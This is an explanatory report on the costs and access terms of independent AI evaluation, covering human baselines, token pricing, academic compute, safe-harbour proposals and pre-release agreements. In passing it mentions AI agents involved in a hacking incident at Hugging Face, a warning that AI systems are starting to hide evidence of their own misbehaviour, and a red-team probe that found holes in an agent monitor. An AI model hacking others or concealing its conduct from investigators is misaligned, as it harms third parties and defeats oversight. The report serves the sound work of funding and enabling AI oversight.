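The cost of human baselines is rising faster than any other term in the formula. In March 2025, the best models had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that took a skilled person about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours by this measure, on a newer and harder set of tasks. One person's attempt costs $150 for a one-hour task and $4,050 for a 27-hour task. Having three people attempt each of 77 tasks of that length would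 cost about $936,000, not including the cost of recruiting people who are good enough. That is more than 50 times the price of 3,000 cached runs on Opus 4.5.

A cheaper option is to estimate how long people would take. METR did this for the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 documented steps. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and separately asked Claude Opus 4.6 to estimate the effort behind each step. The Decoder reports that both methods gave about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, for each 1% of extra speed. If those gains compound, repeating the full 33-fold speed-up as a controlled baseline would cost more than $800,000. Two interviews cost far less, but METR stresses that the resulting figure is very uncertain.

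### METR's six days at OpenAI

The formula fits tests in which the evaluator sets the tasks, but in an investigation of something that has already happened, the runs already exist and the expense is in reading them.

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents were involved in a hacking incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research investigated on site at OpenAI for six days in total. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, they covered the period from 26 June to 13 July, mainly the last week, and took no payment from OpenAI. METR's *A proposal for better informing the public*, published on 14 October 2026, puts the API credits used in those six days at about $400,000.

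At METR's own rate for expert time, three people working eight hours a day for six days cost $21,600. If each of them spent another month preparing and writing up, the total would still be under $100,000. Compute was therefore by far the largest cost, the reverse of the human-baseline case. The investigators presumably spent most of the credits on models that searched the agents' logs for them. At $5 per million tokens, $400,000 covers 80 billion tokens of reading, or more than 500,000 records of the 150,000-token length used above. But investigators usually read a log more than once, because each new question can require another pass through all the records. With 20 such questions, the same credits would cover only about 27,000 records.

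METR estimates that a two-month investigation would need more than $10 million in credits. Simple scaling gives much less:

$400,000 ÷ 6 days × 60 days = $4 million

METR is therefore assuming at least 2.5 times the daily use, about $167,000 a day instead of $67,000. This is plausible because a longer investigation would probably cover more of a company's activity than one incident, with more people asking questions at once. Investigators also spend part of a six-day visit learning how the company stores its logs. But the estimate is based on one short investigation, so it is better treated as an order of magnitude. A funder could reasonably commit $4 million at first and release the rest as use rises.

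### The price of reading quickly

METR also asks for a rate of about 400 million input tokens a minute. That costs $500 a minute, or $30,000 an hour, at GPT-5's list price, and $2,000 a minute, or $120,000 an hour, at the price of Opus 4.5. Re-reading cached logs would cost about a tenth as much. At this rate, reading all 2.5 billion tokens in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's logs would take just over six minutes.

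Reading at full speed for 60 days without a break would cost $43 million at the lower price and $173 million at the higher one. $10 million would cover only about 333 hours at the lower price or 83 hours at the higher one, before any charge for output. METR seems to be asking for a high peak rate that investigators would use in bursts.

A peak like that matters because the investigators are only there for a few days. At 400 million tokens a minute, 80 billion tokens take 200 minutes, so an investigator can ask a question in the morning and follow it up after lunch. At 10 million a minute, the same reading would take five and a half days around the clock, almost the entire visit. The total bill is the same in both cases, so a rate limit can ruin an investigation even if it has plenty of money.

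An evaluator testing a model's abilities has to test the newest model, but can save some money by using an older or smaller one to read the logs. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini cost $0.25 per million input tokens in late 2025, which would bring the price of reading at METR's speed down to $100 a minute. However, a weaker model may miss what a stronger agent has hidden, and METR's *Updates* include a warning from October 2026 that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of their own misbehaviour. As a compromise, a cheap model could sort the logs and pass anything suspicious to a strong one, which would also read a random sample of the logs the cheap model cleared. The evaluator could use that sample to estimate how much the cheap model was missing.

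### Comparing the bills with evaluators' budgets

METR, one of the best-funded independent evaluators, raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 14, 2026, according to its funding update. A two-month investigation costing $10 million would use 14% of that. One investigation a year at each of the four companies in METR's *Frontier Risk Report* would cost $40 million a year, more than half the total, before salaries. Donors' commitments often cover several years, so the full $71 million may not be available in a single year.

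Those commitments are also recent. METR's *Progress Report* (2025), covering September to November, described three areas of work (risk assessment, capabilities and monitoring) and suggested that each could use about $5 million in 2026, or about $15 million in total. One large investigation would have used two-thirds of that total, and the entire Holistic Agent Leaderboard less than 0.3%.

Developers donate credits, so evaluators do not necessarily pay these sums in cash. METR has received tokens from AI companies for its evaluations, research and engineering. AVERI, an auditing institute, refuses money from frontier AI companies and their executives but accepts API credits from six firms, according to MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

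A theft indicates how large the donations can be. In March 2026 attackers stole a METR API key, a secret code that lets software use an account. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* reports that they used it for three weeks, and that a developer had supplied the credits for free. The $600,000 is therefore what the credits would have sold for, not cash that METR lost. The thieves used an average of nearly $29,000 a day, less than half of what METR's investigators later used at OpenAI. METR found no sign that the attackers had reached sensitive information, but it spent more on security afterwards (METR, 2026). That expense belongs in the budget of any evaluator with valuable credits or confidential access, although the formula omits it.

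More tokens would solve only part of the problem. Haggstrom's *The situation we are in* quotes a statement that METR and other independent organisations feel "woefully under-resourced" for the pace of AI development. The statement lists tasks such as building benchmarks fast enough, answering developers' safety claims, and carrying out the assessments that companies and governments request. Most of these need skilled people at least as much as compute. Donated credits would help METR repeat its six days at OpenAI, but would do much less for a team that can't hire someone to write the next benchmark.

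### Falling prices and longer tasks

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the price of a given level of ability, measured by a fixed benchmark score, was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark. Evaluators who repeat last year's test on a model of last year's quality get the full benefit. The price of using the best model has fallen much more slowly. GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens when it came out in March 2023, and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $5 in November 2025. That is a sixfold fall in 32 months, or a halving about once a year.

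Meanwhile the tasks are getting longer. Kinniment and colleagues find that the length of software task a model can complete half the time is doubling about every 3.6 months. Over a year that is a factor of

2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10

If the tokens in a run grow in proportion to the time a person would need for the task, the price per token has to fall tenfold a year to keep the cost of a run at the limit of a model's ability constant. If the price only halves each year, the cost of each run grows about fivefold a year, so a test that costs $17,100 today would cost about $86,000 next year and $430,000 the year after.

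This probably overstates the growth. Better models often need fewer steps for the same job, so the number of tokens per hour of human work can change. Evaluators can also skip the longest tasks when a shorter one would reveal the same ability, for instance by testing only the step of a cyberattack that earlier models could not manage. Still, even if token use grew at half the assumed rate (fivefold a year), the cost of each run would more than double annually. The outlook for human baselines looks worse, because their cost rises with the length of the task and experts' hourly rates aren't falling.

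Cheaper tokens also change how people use them. Three people could not have searched OpenAI's logs by hand in six days, so a few years ago an investigation like METR's would have been cheaper but would have found less. Part of the rise in evaluators' bills therefore comes from work that used to be impossible.

### Telling a mark-up from a real cost

Serving one more request takes chip time, power and staff, and any amount the developer charges above that resource cost is mark-up. The developer could waive the mark-up for evaluators and lose only profit. But if the price mostly reflects chips and electricity, someone has to pay for them whatever the developer decides.

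The Chinese developer DeepSeek published unusually complete figures for one day at the end of February 2025. Its service handled 608 billion input tokens and 168 billion output tokens on an average of about 1,800 Nvidia H800 chips. Pricing each chip at $2 an hour, DeepSeek put the day's cost at $87,072. At the full list price of its R1 model, the same tokens would have brought in $562,027, for a margin of 85%. DeepSeek's real revenue was much lower because many people used the service free or at a discount.

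DeepSeek's 608 billion input tokens a day come to 422 million a minute, just above the speed METR asks for. Processing them cost DeepSeek about $60 a minute, including a large amount of output, while the input alone would have cost about $500 a minute at GPT-5's list price. DeepSeek's model may well need fewer chips per token than the leading American ones, and more than half of its input came from a cache, so the gap doesn't measure OpenAI's mark-up. DeepSeek's figures are more useful for estimating how much hardware METR would need. DeepSeek used 1,800 H800 chips, which calculate about as fast as H100s. OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, so 1,800 chips would be about 0.1% of its compute. Even if a leading closed model needs ten times as many chips per token, METR's peak would occupy about 1% of OpenAI's compute while it lasted.

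Company accounts give a rough margin for the business as a whole. Goldstein and Salib put OpenAI's 2025 spending on running models for users at $5 billion, while Epoch AI's figures imply about $8 billion. Revenue was a little over $13 billion, which leaves a margin of about 40% to 60% after the cost of serving users. The margin on paid API use could be higher, because that cost includes serving hundreds of millions of people who use ChatGPT without paying. It could also be lower, if subscriptions are more profitable than the API.

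Published discounts are another clue. OpenAI and Anthropic have both charged half price for batch requests, which they can complete at any time within 24 hours. A company would not normally sell for long below the extra cost of serving a customer, so for customers who can wait, that cost is probably no more than half the list price. Evaluators who run 3,000 independent tests can often wait a day, but investigators who need an answer before their next question usually can't. The batch price is a weaker guide to the cost of serving these investigators, because the developer has to keep chips free for busy hours.

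If the mark-up is about half the price, selling to METR at cost would reduce a $10 million investigation to roughly $5 million. The investigation would still cost over 100 times as much as the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, mostly because it uses more tokens. A regulator who eliminated the developer's profit would therefore still need a few million dollars for each investigation of this kind.

Part of the developer's own cost is profit for other companies. The cloud companies that rent out the chips add a margin, and so does Nvidia, at over 70% of its revenue. If a dollar's worth of tokens costs the developer 50 cents to serve, and half of that pays for Nvidia chips, about 17 cents of the dollar is Nvidia's margin. The developer can't waive this margin for an evaluator, but if it reflects market power, more competition in chips would eventually lower the evaluator's bill.

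All of this assumes that the developer has chips to spare. When it is turning paying customers away, it could have sold any chip time it gives to an evaluator, so the opportunity cost of the tokens is close to the full list price even if the electricity costs a few cents. The same credits can therefore cost a developer almost nothing on a quiet night and a lot on a busy afternoon. Public data on margins average over both situations, so they can't show which one applies. Developers have hourly records of how many chips were busy and how many requests they refused or delayed, which would show this, but they don't generally publish them.

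## What academic safety researchers can run and are allowed to test

METR's investigators used about $400,000 of API credits in six days at OpenAI. Most academic safety researchers work with far less. They typically have a few university-owned chips, some models that anyone can download, and an ordinary account with the developer of a closed model. The chips determine which models they can run themselves, and the account's terms restrict what they may test.

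### The compute divide in 2024

*The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) used the term "compute divide" for the gap in computing power between large technology firms and less prestigious universities. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) later measured the gap between industry and universities.

They first asked who builds large models. From a dataset of about 650 notable models, they picked out the quarter that used the most training compute for their time. University labs built around 65% of these in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s, while teams from industry alone built 81% in 2022. They then compared the hardware that teams reported in papers at NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine-learning conference. Teams with industry members used hardware five times as powerful, and about 30% of them had better equipment than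 any academic team. (The paper gives two sample sizes for this comparison, 2,333 in a caption and 519 in its methods, so the factor of five is rough.)

Besiroglu and colleagues expect scrutiny to suffer as a result. Companies have commercial reasons to find flaws in their own models, but academics can criticise those models independently and are more likely to publish what they find. Google reportedly dismissed an employee over a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models. Among 94 papers that presented new models, those written entirely by industry researchers were also about 32 percentage points less likely to come with code.

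These numbers are limited evidence about scrutiny because they mostly cover who trains models, and testing a model takes far less compute. The same study found that the number of NeurIPS papers examining BERT, a language model Google released openly in 2018, more than tripled between 2019 and 2021. So academics were studying at least one company's model more, even as they built a smaller share of the large models.

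*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 researchers at 35 institutions, most of them PhD students, in April 2024 about the computing hardware they could use. A typical respondent could use between one and eight GPUs (graphics processors, the most common AI chips) for days at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Some waited two or three days to use their university's machines, and 41% could not link several machines for one job. The sample is small, and respondents volunteered after seeing the survey on Twitter, on Slack or through colleagues. Access also varied widely between institutions, from a college with four desktop graphics cards and no cluster to Swiss universities that were about to share 10,000 H100 GPUs.

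Khandelwal and colleagues then timed training on such hardware and estimated that four Nvidia A100 chips could train Pythia-1B, a small language model with a billion parameters (weights), in 18 days. The original developers used 64 GPUs for three days, or more than twice as many GPU-days. But a version with 6.9 billion parameters would take the same four chips 170 days. Training even a modest language model from scratch was therefore out of reach for most respondents. Between 70% and 80% used their GPUs for lighter work, such as fine-tuning, inference and training small models, and 57% used them to analyse models. These uses are closer to what safety testing requires.

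### What universities have now

The 2024 survey is still the standard reference for the hardware available to academics, and *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) quoted it in November 2026. More recent evidence comes from *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026), which examined 13,921 papers from three leading conferences on language processing. For each paper that reported its hardware, the study multiplied the number of GPUs in the paper's largest setup by the chip's peak speed. The median rose almost 14-fold, from 91 trillion operations a second in 2020 to 1,248 trillion in 2025.

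The 2025 figure equals four A100s, a chip Nvidia launched in 2020. Only 11.7% of the 2025 papers that gave a GPU count used nine or more GPUs. Papers with industry authors had higher medians, so the typical university paper probably used fewer than four A100s.

These counts may be too low, because papers often don't count experiments left out of the final version. Hao, Huang and colleagues surveyed 229 first authors for *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025). They could compare the published number of GPUs with the first author's answer for 140 papers. The author reported using more GPUs than the paper stated in 46% of these cases, and fewer in 15%.

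The number of chips a university owns is also a poor guide to how many one researcher can get. *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025) reports an average of 355 GPUs per 1,000 active users, mostly A100s. That is enough for about 89 of the 1,000 to use four GPUs each at the same time, although many users need none. *An Empirical Analysis of High-Performance Computing Education in Germany* (2026) counted 87 academic clusters, including five GPU-based systems among the world's 500 fastest supercomputers. Ten of the 87 served only particular research groups, and twelve required outsiders to submit a proposal for peer review. In the United States, Allen and Taufer report that researchers at the most research-intensive universities made up 71% of the users of shared national computing resources from 2014 to 2023.

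It is less clear how much this holds research back. Chen and colleagues found that the best-equipped fifth of papers accounted for 84% to 90% of reported computing power in 2020–2023 but only 27% to 32% of citations. After they adjusted for topic, year and similar factors, a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a rise of only 3.5 points in a paper's citation percentile. Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in the United States for *Resource Democratization*, and the answers also contradicted the popular view that compute is the main barrier.

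So four GPUs are enough for influential work. But a study of published papers leaves out the experiments researchers couldn't afford to run. Citations are also a poor measure of scrutiny, because a careful test that finds nothing wrong with a model may be valuable to a regulator but attract few citations.

### Experiments that depend on a company's model

Many academics avoid the hardware problem by paying for a closed model through its API, which ties their results to a model they don't control. In *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026) measured this dependence in 74,029 papers published between 2018 and June 2026 in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language processing. They used a language model to list the models each paper used, then checked a sample of 100 papers by hand and found the list about 95% accurate.

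Since 2023, nearly half of the papers have used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Over the whole period, 20,575 papers did so. Of these, 95% used OpenAI's models, 23% Google's and 16% Anthropic's (a paper can use several). These papers are about language technology, and many may have used a closed model only as a tool, such as for labeling data. The share for safety research could be different. Still, much of what researchers believe about language models in general may really be about one company's products.

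Those products don't last long. Of the 20,575 papers, 71.6% used at least one version that its developer had since deprecated, meaning the developer had announced its retirement. About a third (34.3%) used one that the developer had already shut down. For 1,348 papers, every closed model they used from the three companies had been shut down, so nobody could repeat those experiments through an official interface. Only 14% of mentions gave the exact version, so Dong and colleagues had to assign retirement dates to many papers from a general name such as "GPT-4", which makes the counts less certain.

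After a model is shut down, other researchers can still check the original study's saved outputs, if its authors published them. That would reveal a scoring mistake, but nobody can try a new prompt. Researchers can also repeat the experiment on the replacement model, but if the result differs, they can't tell whether the first study was wrong or the model changed. Dong and colleagues propose that authors publish their raw outputs or run the same test on a named open-weight model that others can use later. If neither is possible, they propose that authors state that nobody will be able to replicate the work exactly. Safety flaws in retired models still matter because claims about whether models are getting safer, or whether a test works, depend on comparisons with old models.

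Dong and colleagues also worry about price changes, because one company's decision alters the cost of a large share of a field's experiments at once. They did not measure the effect, but if the price doubles, a lab with a fixed budget can afford only 1,500 of the 3,000 runs in the earlier example, and its chance of catching a one-in-a-thousand failure drops from 95% to 78%. A lab repeating the study would then be more likely to miss the failure and might wrongly conclude that the developer had fixed it. A shutdown may also raise the price, if the replacement model costs more per token.

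Governments can cut off access too. Dong and colleagues mention that the US government suspended access to Anthropic's Fable model in 2026. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model from a researcher who has already downloaded it.

### Matching the model to the question

More than half of the papers since 2023 used an open-weight model, and the median size was 8 billion parameters. Memory is one reason for that size. At the usual precision, a model takes two bytes per parameter, so 8 billion parameters need 16 gigabytes and fit on a desktop graphics card that cost $1,300 in 2024. A model with 70 billion parameters needs 140 gigabytes, or two 80-gigabyte A100s. Amazon's Ergo, released in December 2026, has 1.1 trillion parameters and needs 2,200 gigabytes, or 28 of those A100s, not counting working memory.

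Compressing the weights to half a byte each would let Ergo run on eight A100s, but compression can alter the behaviour a safety researcher wants to measure. Full fine-tuning with standard methods takes roughly 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or about 220 A100s for Ergo. Lighter methods leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of extra ones, which takes little more memory than running the model.

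A funded project can afford to rent machines for a short study. Four linked machines with eight chips each would cost about $10,750 a week at $2 per chip-hour, the rate DeepSeek used in its published accounts. But most of the academics in the 2024 survey had no cloud budget, and many universities couldn't link machines to run such a model on site.

| Question | What the researcher needs | Typical obstacle |
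|---|---|---|
| Does a new method of detecting deception or removing harmful knowledge work at all? | Small open-weight models, one to four GPUs | Skill and time |
| Does the result hold for highly capable models? Can a model carry out a long cyberattack? | The largest open-weight models, about 30 GPUs at full precision | Money, linked machines |
| How does a particular product respond to its users? | The closed model, through its API | Price, terms of service, blocked requests |
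| What is happening inside that product when it misbehaves? | The closed model's weights or activations | The developer's consent |
| Which training data caused a behaviour? | Training data, code and earlier versions of the model | Few developers publish them |

Downloading a model's weights doesn't tell a researcher what data it was trained on. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Lambert's *Open Language Models* (2026) lists model families that release their data and code as well as their weights, such as Pythia, OLMo, SmolLM and Marin. With these, a researcher can search the training data for the source of a behaviour, or remove some of the data and train again, which only the developer can do for a closed model.

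### How far open-weight models trail

Open-weight models are useful substitutes for the best closed models if they are close to them in capability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by finding when a public closed model first matched each open-weight model's score on an index that combines many benchmarks. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese developer Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind.

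Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026 on its own index of general ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind at hacking. *How far behind are open models?*, a forum post that used 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests whose questions are public and eight to ten months on private ones. The private tests are probably more reliable, because public questions can end up in training data and may make some open-weight models look better than they are. All these figures compare open-weight models with released closed models, so the gap with unreleased models inside companies may be larger.

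An open-weight model that is a few months behind the best closed models can be much less capable. By Kinniment and colleagues' measure, the length of software tasks that models can handle doubles every 3.6 months, so a four-month lag means that the best closed models can handle tasks about twice as long. Hao and colleagues' respondents reported a median project length of 123 days. If a team starts with an open-weight model four months behind and finishes four months later, the best closed models will, at that rate, handle tasks nearly five times as long as the team's model can.

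Whether the result applies to a closed model depends on what the team studied. A method that works on several sizes of model from several developers will probably work on a closed model too, especially if the effect doesn't weaken as the models get larger. A result from a single 8-billion-parameter model is much weaker evidence, because the model may lack the ability that makes the problem interesting. For example, testing a monitor on a model that can't plan ahead doesn't establish whether the monitor would catch a model that does.

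Findings about dangerous abilities carry over in only one direction. If an open-weight model can do something harmful, a more capable closed model probably can too once someone removes its safeguards. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report in which GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, at roughly $1,000 each. Since GLM-5.3 trails by half a year on hacking, the leading closed models could presumably do this earlier. But if GLM-5.3 had failed, that would have said little about them. (The same ability is available to attackers, a risk that the later section on dangerous capabilities takes up.)

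Findings about how readily a model refuses harmful requests carry over least from models researchers can run themselves to a developer's product. The product's refusals depend on the developer's own safety training and on filters outside the model, so researchers have to test the product itself.

### Terms of service, bans and blocked requests

Researchers need an account to test the product, and must follow the company's rules to keep it. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, reviewed the early 2024 policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Inflection, Midjourney and Cohere. Most of these companies prohibited much of what safety researchers do, including jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety training). The bans were meant to deter criminals, but they made no clear exception for research. A company could close a researcher's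 account without giving a reason, or sue the researcher.

Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, suspended people most often. It repeatedly suspended an artist who had shown that its model reproduced copyrighted images. The lost subscriptions cost hundreds of dollars in total, and Midjourney also blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made it hard to open a new account. A suspension could also interrupt all of a university researcher's other work, which may depend on the same account.

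Some researchers also picked less sensitive topics, or shared their findings only with close contacts. This evidence comes from informal conversations among people who had chosen to do safety research, so it can't show how many others gave up. Enforcement was often lax, particularly at OpenAI, but the risk of losing an account helps explain why so much testing used Meta's Llama models, which researchers could run on their own machines. Open-weight models are therefore popular partly because of terms of service, and giving researchers more chips would not change that.

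Some legal conditions still apply after a model is downloaded. The Llama 2 licence, for example, ended a user's rights if they used the model's outputs in an intellectual-property lawsuit. But a developer can't easily stop someone from running a copy they already have.

Automatic blocking is a separate obstacle. Dong and colleagues point out that Anthropic and OpenAI filter requests that seem related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The filters are usually small classifiers, which sometimes block legitimate work. A researcher studying whether a model could help a novice make a pathogen may get no answer, even with a paid account in good standing.

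### The safe harbour proposal

Longpre and colleagues ask developers to make two promises to people who test released models in good faith. One, the legal safe harbour, is a promise not to sue, which would cover claims under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American anti-hacking law, and under copyright law's ban on breaking technical locks. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, respect users' privacy, avoid harming anyone and keep their findings confidential for an agreed period, usually up to 90 days. The company could not be the sole judge of whether a researcher had acted in good faith.

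Under the technical safe harbour, a company would try not to suspend the accounts of good-faith researchers. It would also let them appeal suspensions and restore accounts it had closed by mistake. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or non-profits could approve researchers in advance, give them traceable API keys and take responsibility for any misuse. Meta has already shared social media data with academics through the University of Michigan in a similar way. If a company didn't want outsiders to approve users, it could at least run a transparent appeals process.

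One objection is that criminals would claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that the protection depends on what a person did, which a court can examine afterwards. This works well for lawsuits, which are slow, but it is less convincing for account suspensions, because a company that sees someone asking about nerve agents has to decide at once. Approving researchers in advance handles this better than hearing appeals, although Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a company could choose only a few friendly partners.

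Neither promise would give researchers everything they need. A company can't waive criminal law, so someone who tests whether an image model will produce illegal pictures would still need the government to grant legal protection. A researcher fully protected from suspension could still get no answers from the model, because the proposal does not require the company to turn off its filters. To have the filters turned off, the researcher needs a separate agreement like those METR has with some developers.

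OpenAI was the first to respond. After reading a draft, it extended its safe harbour for security research to cover "academic model safety research", though Longpre and colleagues thought the scope was still ambiguous. Anthropic and Meta had safe harbours that covered only traditional security flaws, such as breaking into other people's accounts, and both companies made the final decision about who was acting in good faith. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the proposal in March 2024.

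Progress after that was slow. In February 2025, Stanford HAI's policy brief *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* concluded that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. Several of the same researchers wrote the brief, and it rests on the same review of seven companies, so it is not independent confirmation. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) noted in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that Congress had encouraged companies to protect security research but not AI safety research. In June 2025, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues recommended to California's governor, in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, that outside evaluators have safe harbours. Dong and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that only large corporations could use unfiltered models. That is slightly too strong, since OpenAI gave METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer restrictions, but it seems right for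 ordinary academics.

Companies revise their terms often, so the 2024 review is more useful as a guide to what to look for than as a record of what each company allows. Before starting a test, a researcher should check whether the developer's safe harbour covers the model's behaviour as well as software bugs, and whether it protects the researcher's account or only rules out a lawsuit. A safe harbour offers much less protection if the company alone decides what counts as good faith.

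## Access terms for evaluators before release and inside companies

An evaluator has to negotiate a separate agreement with the developer to test a model before release or to see how the company uses AI internally, because an ordinary account doesn't give that access. The wording of the agreement strongly affects what the evaluator can find and how much of it the public will hear.

### A few days and a shared endpoint

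In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some pre-release testers had days with a new model where they used to have weeks. It also reported that researchers often shared a single API endpoint (the address their software sends requests to) with other testers, so they soon hit its rate limit.

A short window and a low cap make each other worse, because the number of runs a tester can finish is

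runs = tokens per minute × minutes ÷ tokens per run

Suppose five testers equally share an endpoint capped at 2 million input tokens a minute, and each runs the 100-step agent task priced earlier, in which the model reads about 7.6 million tokens. If the cap counts text that the model re-reads, each tester can finish about 380 runs in five days, which gives a 32% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in a thousand runs. With the whole endpoint, a tester could finish about 1,900 runs in that time and have an 85% chance. With a fifth of the endpoint for four weeks, a tester could finish about 2,100 runs and have an 88% chance. An evaluator can therefore ask for either more time or a higher cap, whichever the developer minds less. More time may delay a release, while a higher cap takes chips from other work.

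Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that companies give access to unreleased models voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side". Chan thought this explained the short access windows, the limited API access and the expense of benchmarks. That is convincing for the windows and API limits, which the developer sets, but less so for benchmarks, because some of their costs don't depend on the developer's goodwill. The head of EquiStamp, an evaluation company, said that a harder version of one cybersecurity test would require buying details of unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments.

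Evaluators can gain time by starting on an unfinished model. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that surveys AI companies on their safety practices, that assessors of its o3 model had received early checkpoints as well as the final candidates. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training. Testers can build and debug their tests on an early checkpoint, then repeat them on the version the company plans to release. But even a long testing period before release comes too late for some risks. Apollo Research points out that no test of a final checkpoint could have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

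### What the European code asks for

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, has the most detailed official list of what evaluators should get. The code is voluntary, but developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites the appendix that requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their models. A signatory can skip this testing if the model is no riskier than a comparable one that has already gone through the process, or if it searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

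Under the code, evaluation teams should also have adequate access to the model, including its internal activations and a version with few safeguards where appropriate. They should have adequate information, staff, engineering support and time (for most evaluations, the 20 business days mentioned earlier), and compute budgets that allow for long runs, many runs at once and repeats. For the period after release, signatories agree to give some outside evaluators free access, not to retaliate against good-faith testing, and not to delay publication for more than 30 business days without an exceptional reason.

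The code therefore treats compute as something the evaluator needs, but it uses the word "adequate" without setting a number of tokens or chips. An evaluator should define the word in numbers before signing an agreement based on the code. To finish 3,000 of the agent runs above in 20 business days (28 calendar days), a tester needs about 560,000 input tokens a minute around the clock. If a developer offers 100,000 a minute, the tester can finish about 530 runs in that time, and the two sides can then debate whether that is adequate.

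Charnock and colleagues report that an Illinois law, SB 315, requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with it. Such an audit may reveal that a company ignored its own safety plan, but the provision doesn't specify which models an outsider may test or how thoroughly.

### Reading an agreement clause by clause

Most access agreements are private, but a few evaluators and developers have published terms. The table lists the clauses to check and whether each mainly limits the evaluator's computing capacity, permission to investigate, or freedom to share findings.

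| Clause | What to check | Mainly concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Is it the final model, an earlier checkpoint or a version without safeguards? Will the developer report changes? | Permission |
| Depth of access | Outputs only, or also chain of thought, internals, logs and staff? | Permission |
| Rate limit | How many tokens a minute? Do other testers share them? | Compute |
| Time | When does access start, and does the period lengthen if something breaks? | Permission |
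| Payment for compute | Who pays, up to what amount? | Compute |
| Publication | Does the developer approve the report or only receive notice? | Secrecy |
| Redaction | Which categories, who decides, and may the evaluator reveal that it happened? | Secrecy |
| Security | Whose devices? Does the developer keep the evaluator's tests? | Permission and secrecy |
| Termination | Who can end the work, and may the evaluator say so? | Permission |

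OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts with pre-release testers. Under one of them, a tester may publish non-commercial research if OpenAI approves it in writing and it discloses no confidential information. Confidential information includes any model that is not public on the proposed publication date, the model's outputs, and anything the tester made by using it. The definition of a model includes "versions and snapshots".

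Under the first excerpt, testers need OpenAI's consent to publish results from a version that never became public, such as a helpful-only version or a checkpoint that OpenAI changed before launch. If a tester found that a helpful-only version gave usable instructions for making a toxin, they would still need consent to publish that result after the product launched. A second excerpt lets researchers publish results from the public version without approval, and most of its confidentiality duties end after two years, except for trade secrets. A third excerpt makes the terms of the agreement confidential too, so readers of a published evaluation may not know what the testers had to leave out.

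Some developers keep the prompts that testers send and could train on them, deliberately or by accident. The next model would then score better without being any safer. OpenAI offers "zero-data retention where needed", meaning that it doesn't store the tester's requests. It also offers to pay all its outside assessors in money or API credits, which some decline, and never makes payment depend on the result.

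Computing capacity did limit what outsiders could do in one case OpenAI described. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models, the company fine-tuned them to be as dangerous as possible, to estimate what a malicious user could achieve. It asked outside assessors to review its methods and results rather than repeat the experiment, because few organisations beyond the major developers had the necessary infrastructure and expertise. The reviewers' advice changed the final procedure, and OpenAI recorded which suggestions it adopted and why it rejected the rest. But reviewers who can't rerun an experiment have to trust that the company ran it properly.

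### The embedded agreements of autumn 2026

The first attempts to place evaluators inside a company were small. Charnock and colleagues report that in March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities the company hadn't known about. During the six-day investigation at OpenAI that summer, METR and Redwood Research could not query the model involved in the Hugging Face incident or directly access the relevant infrastructure data.

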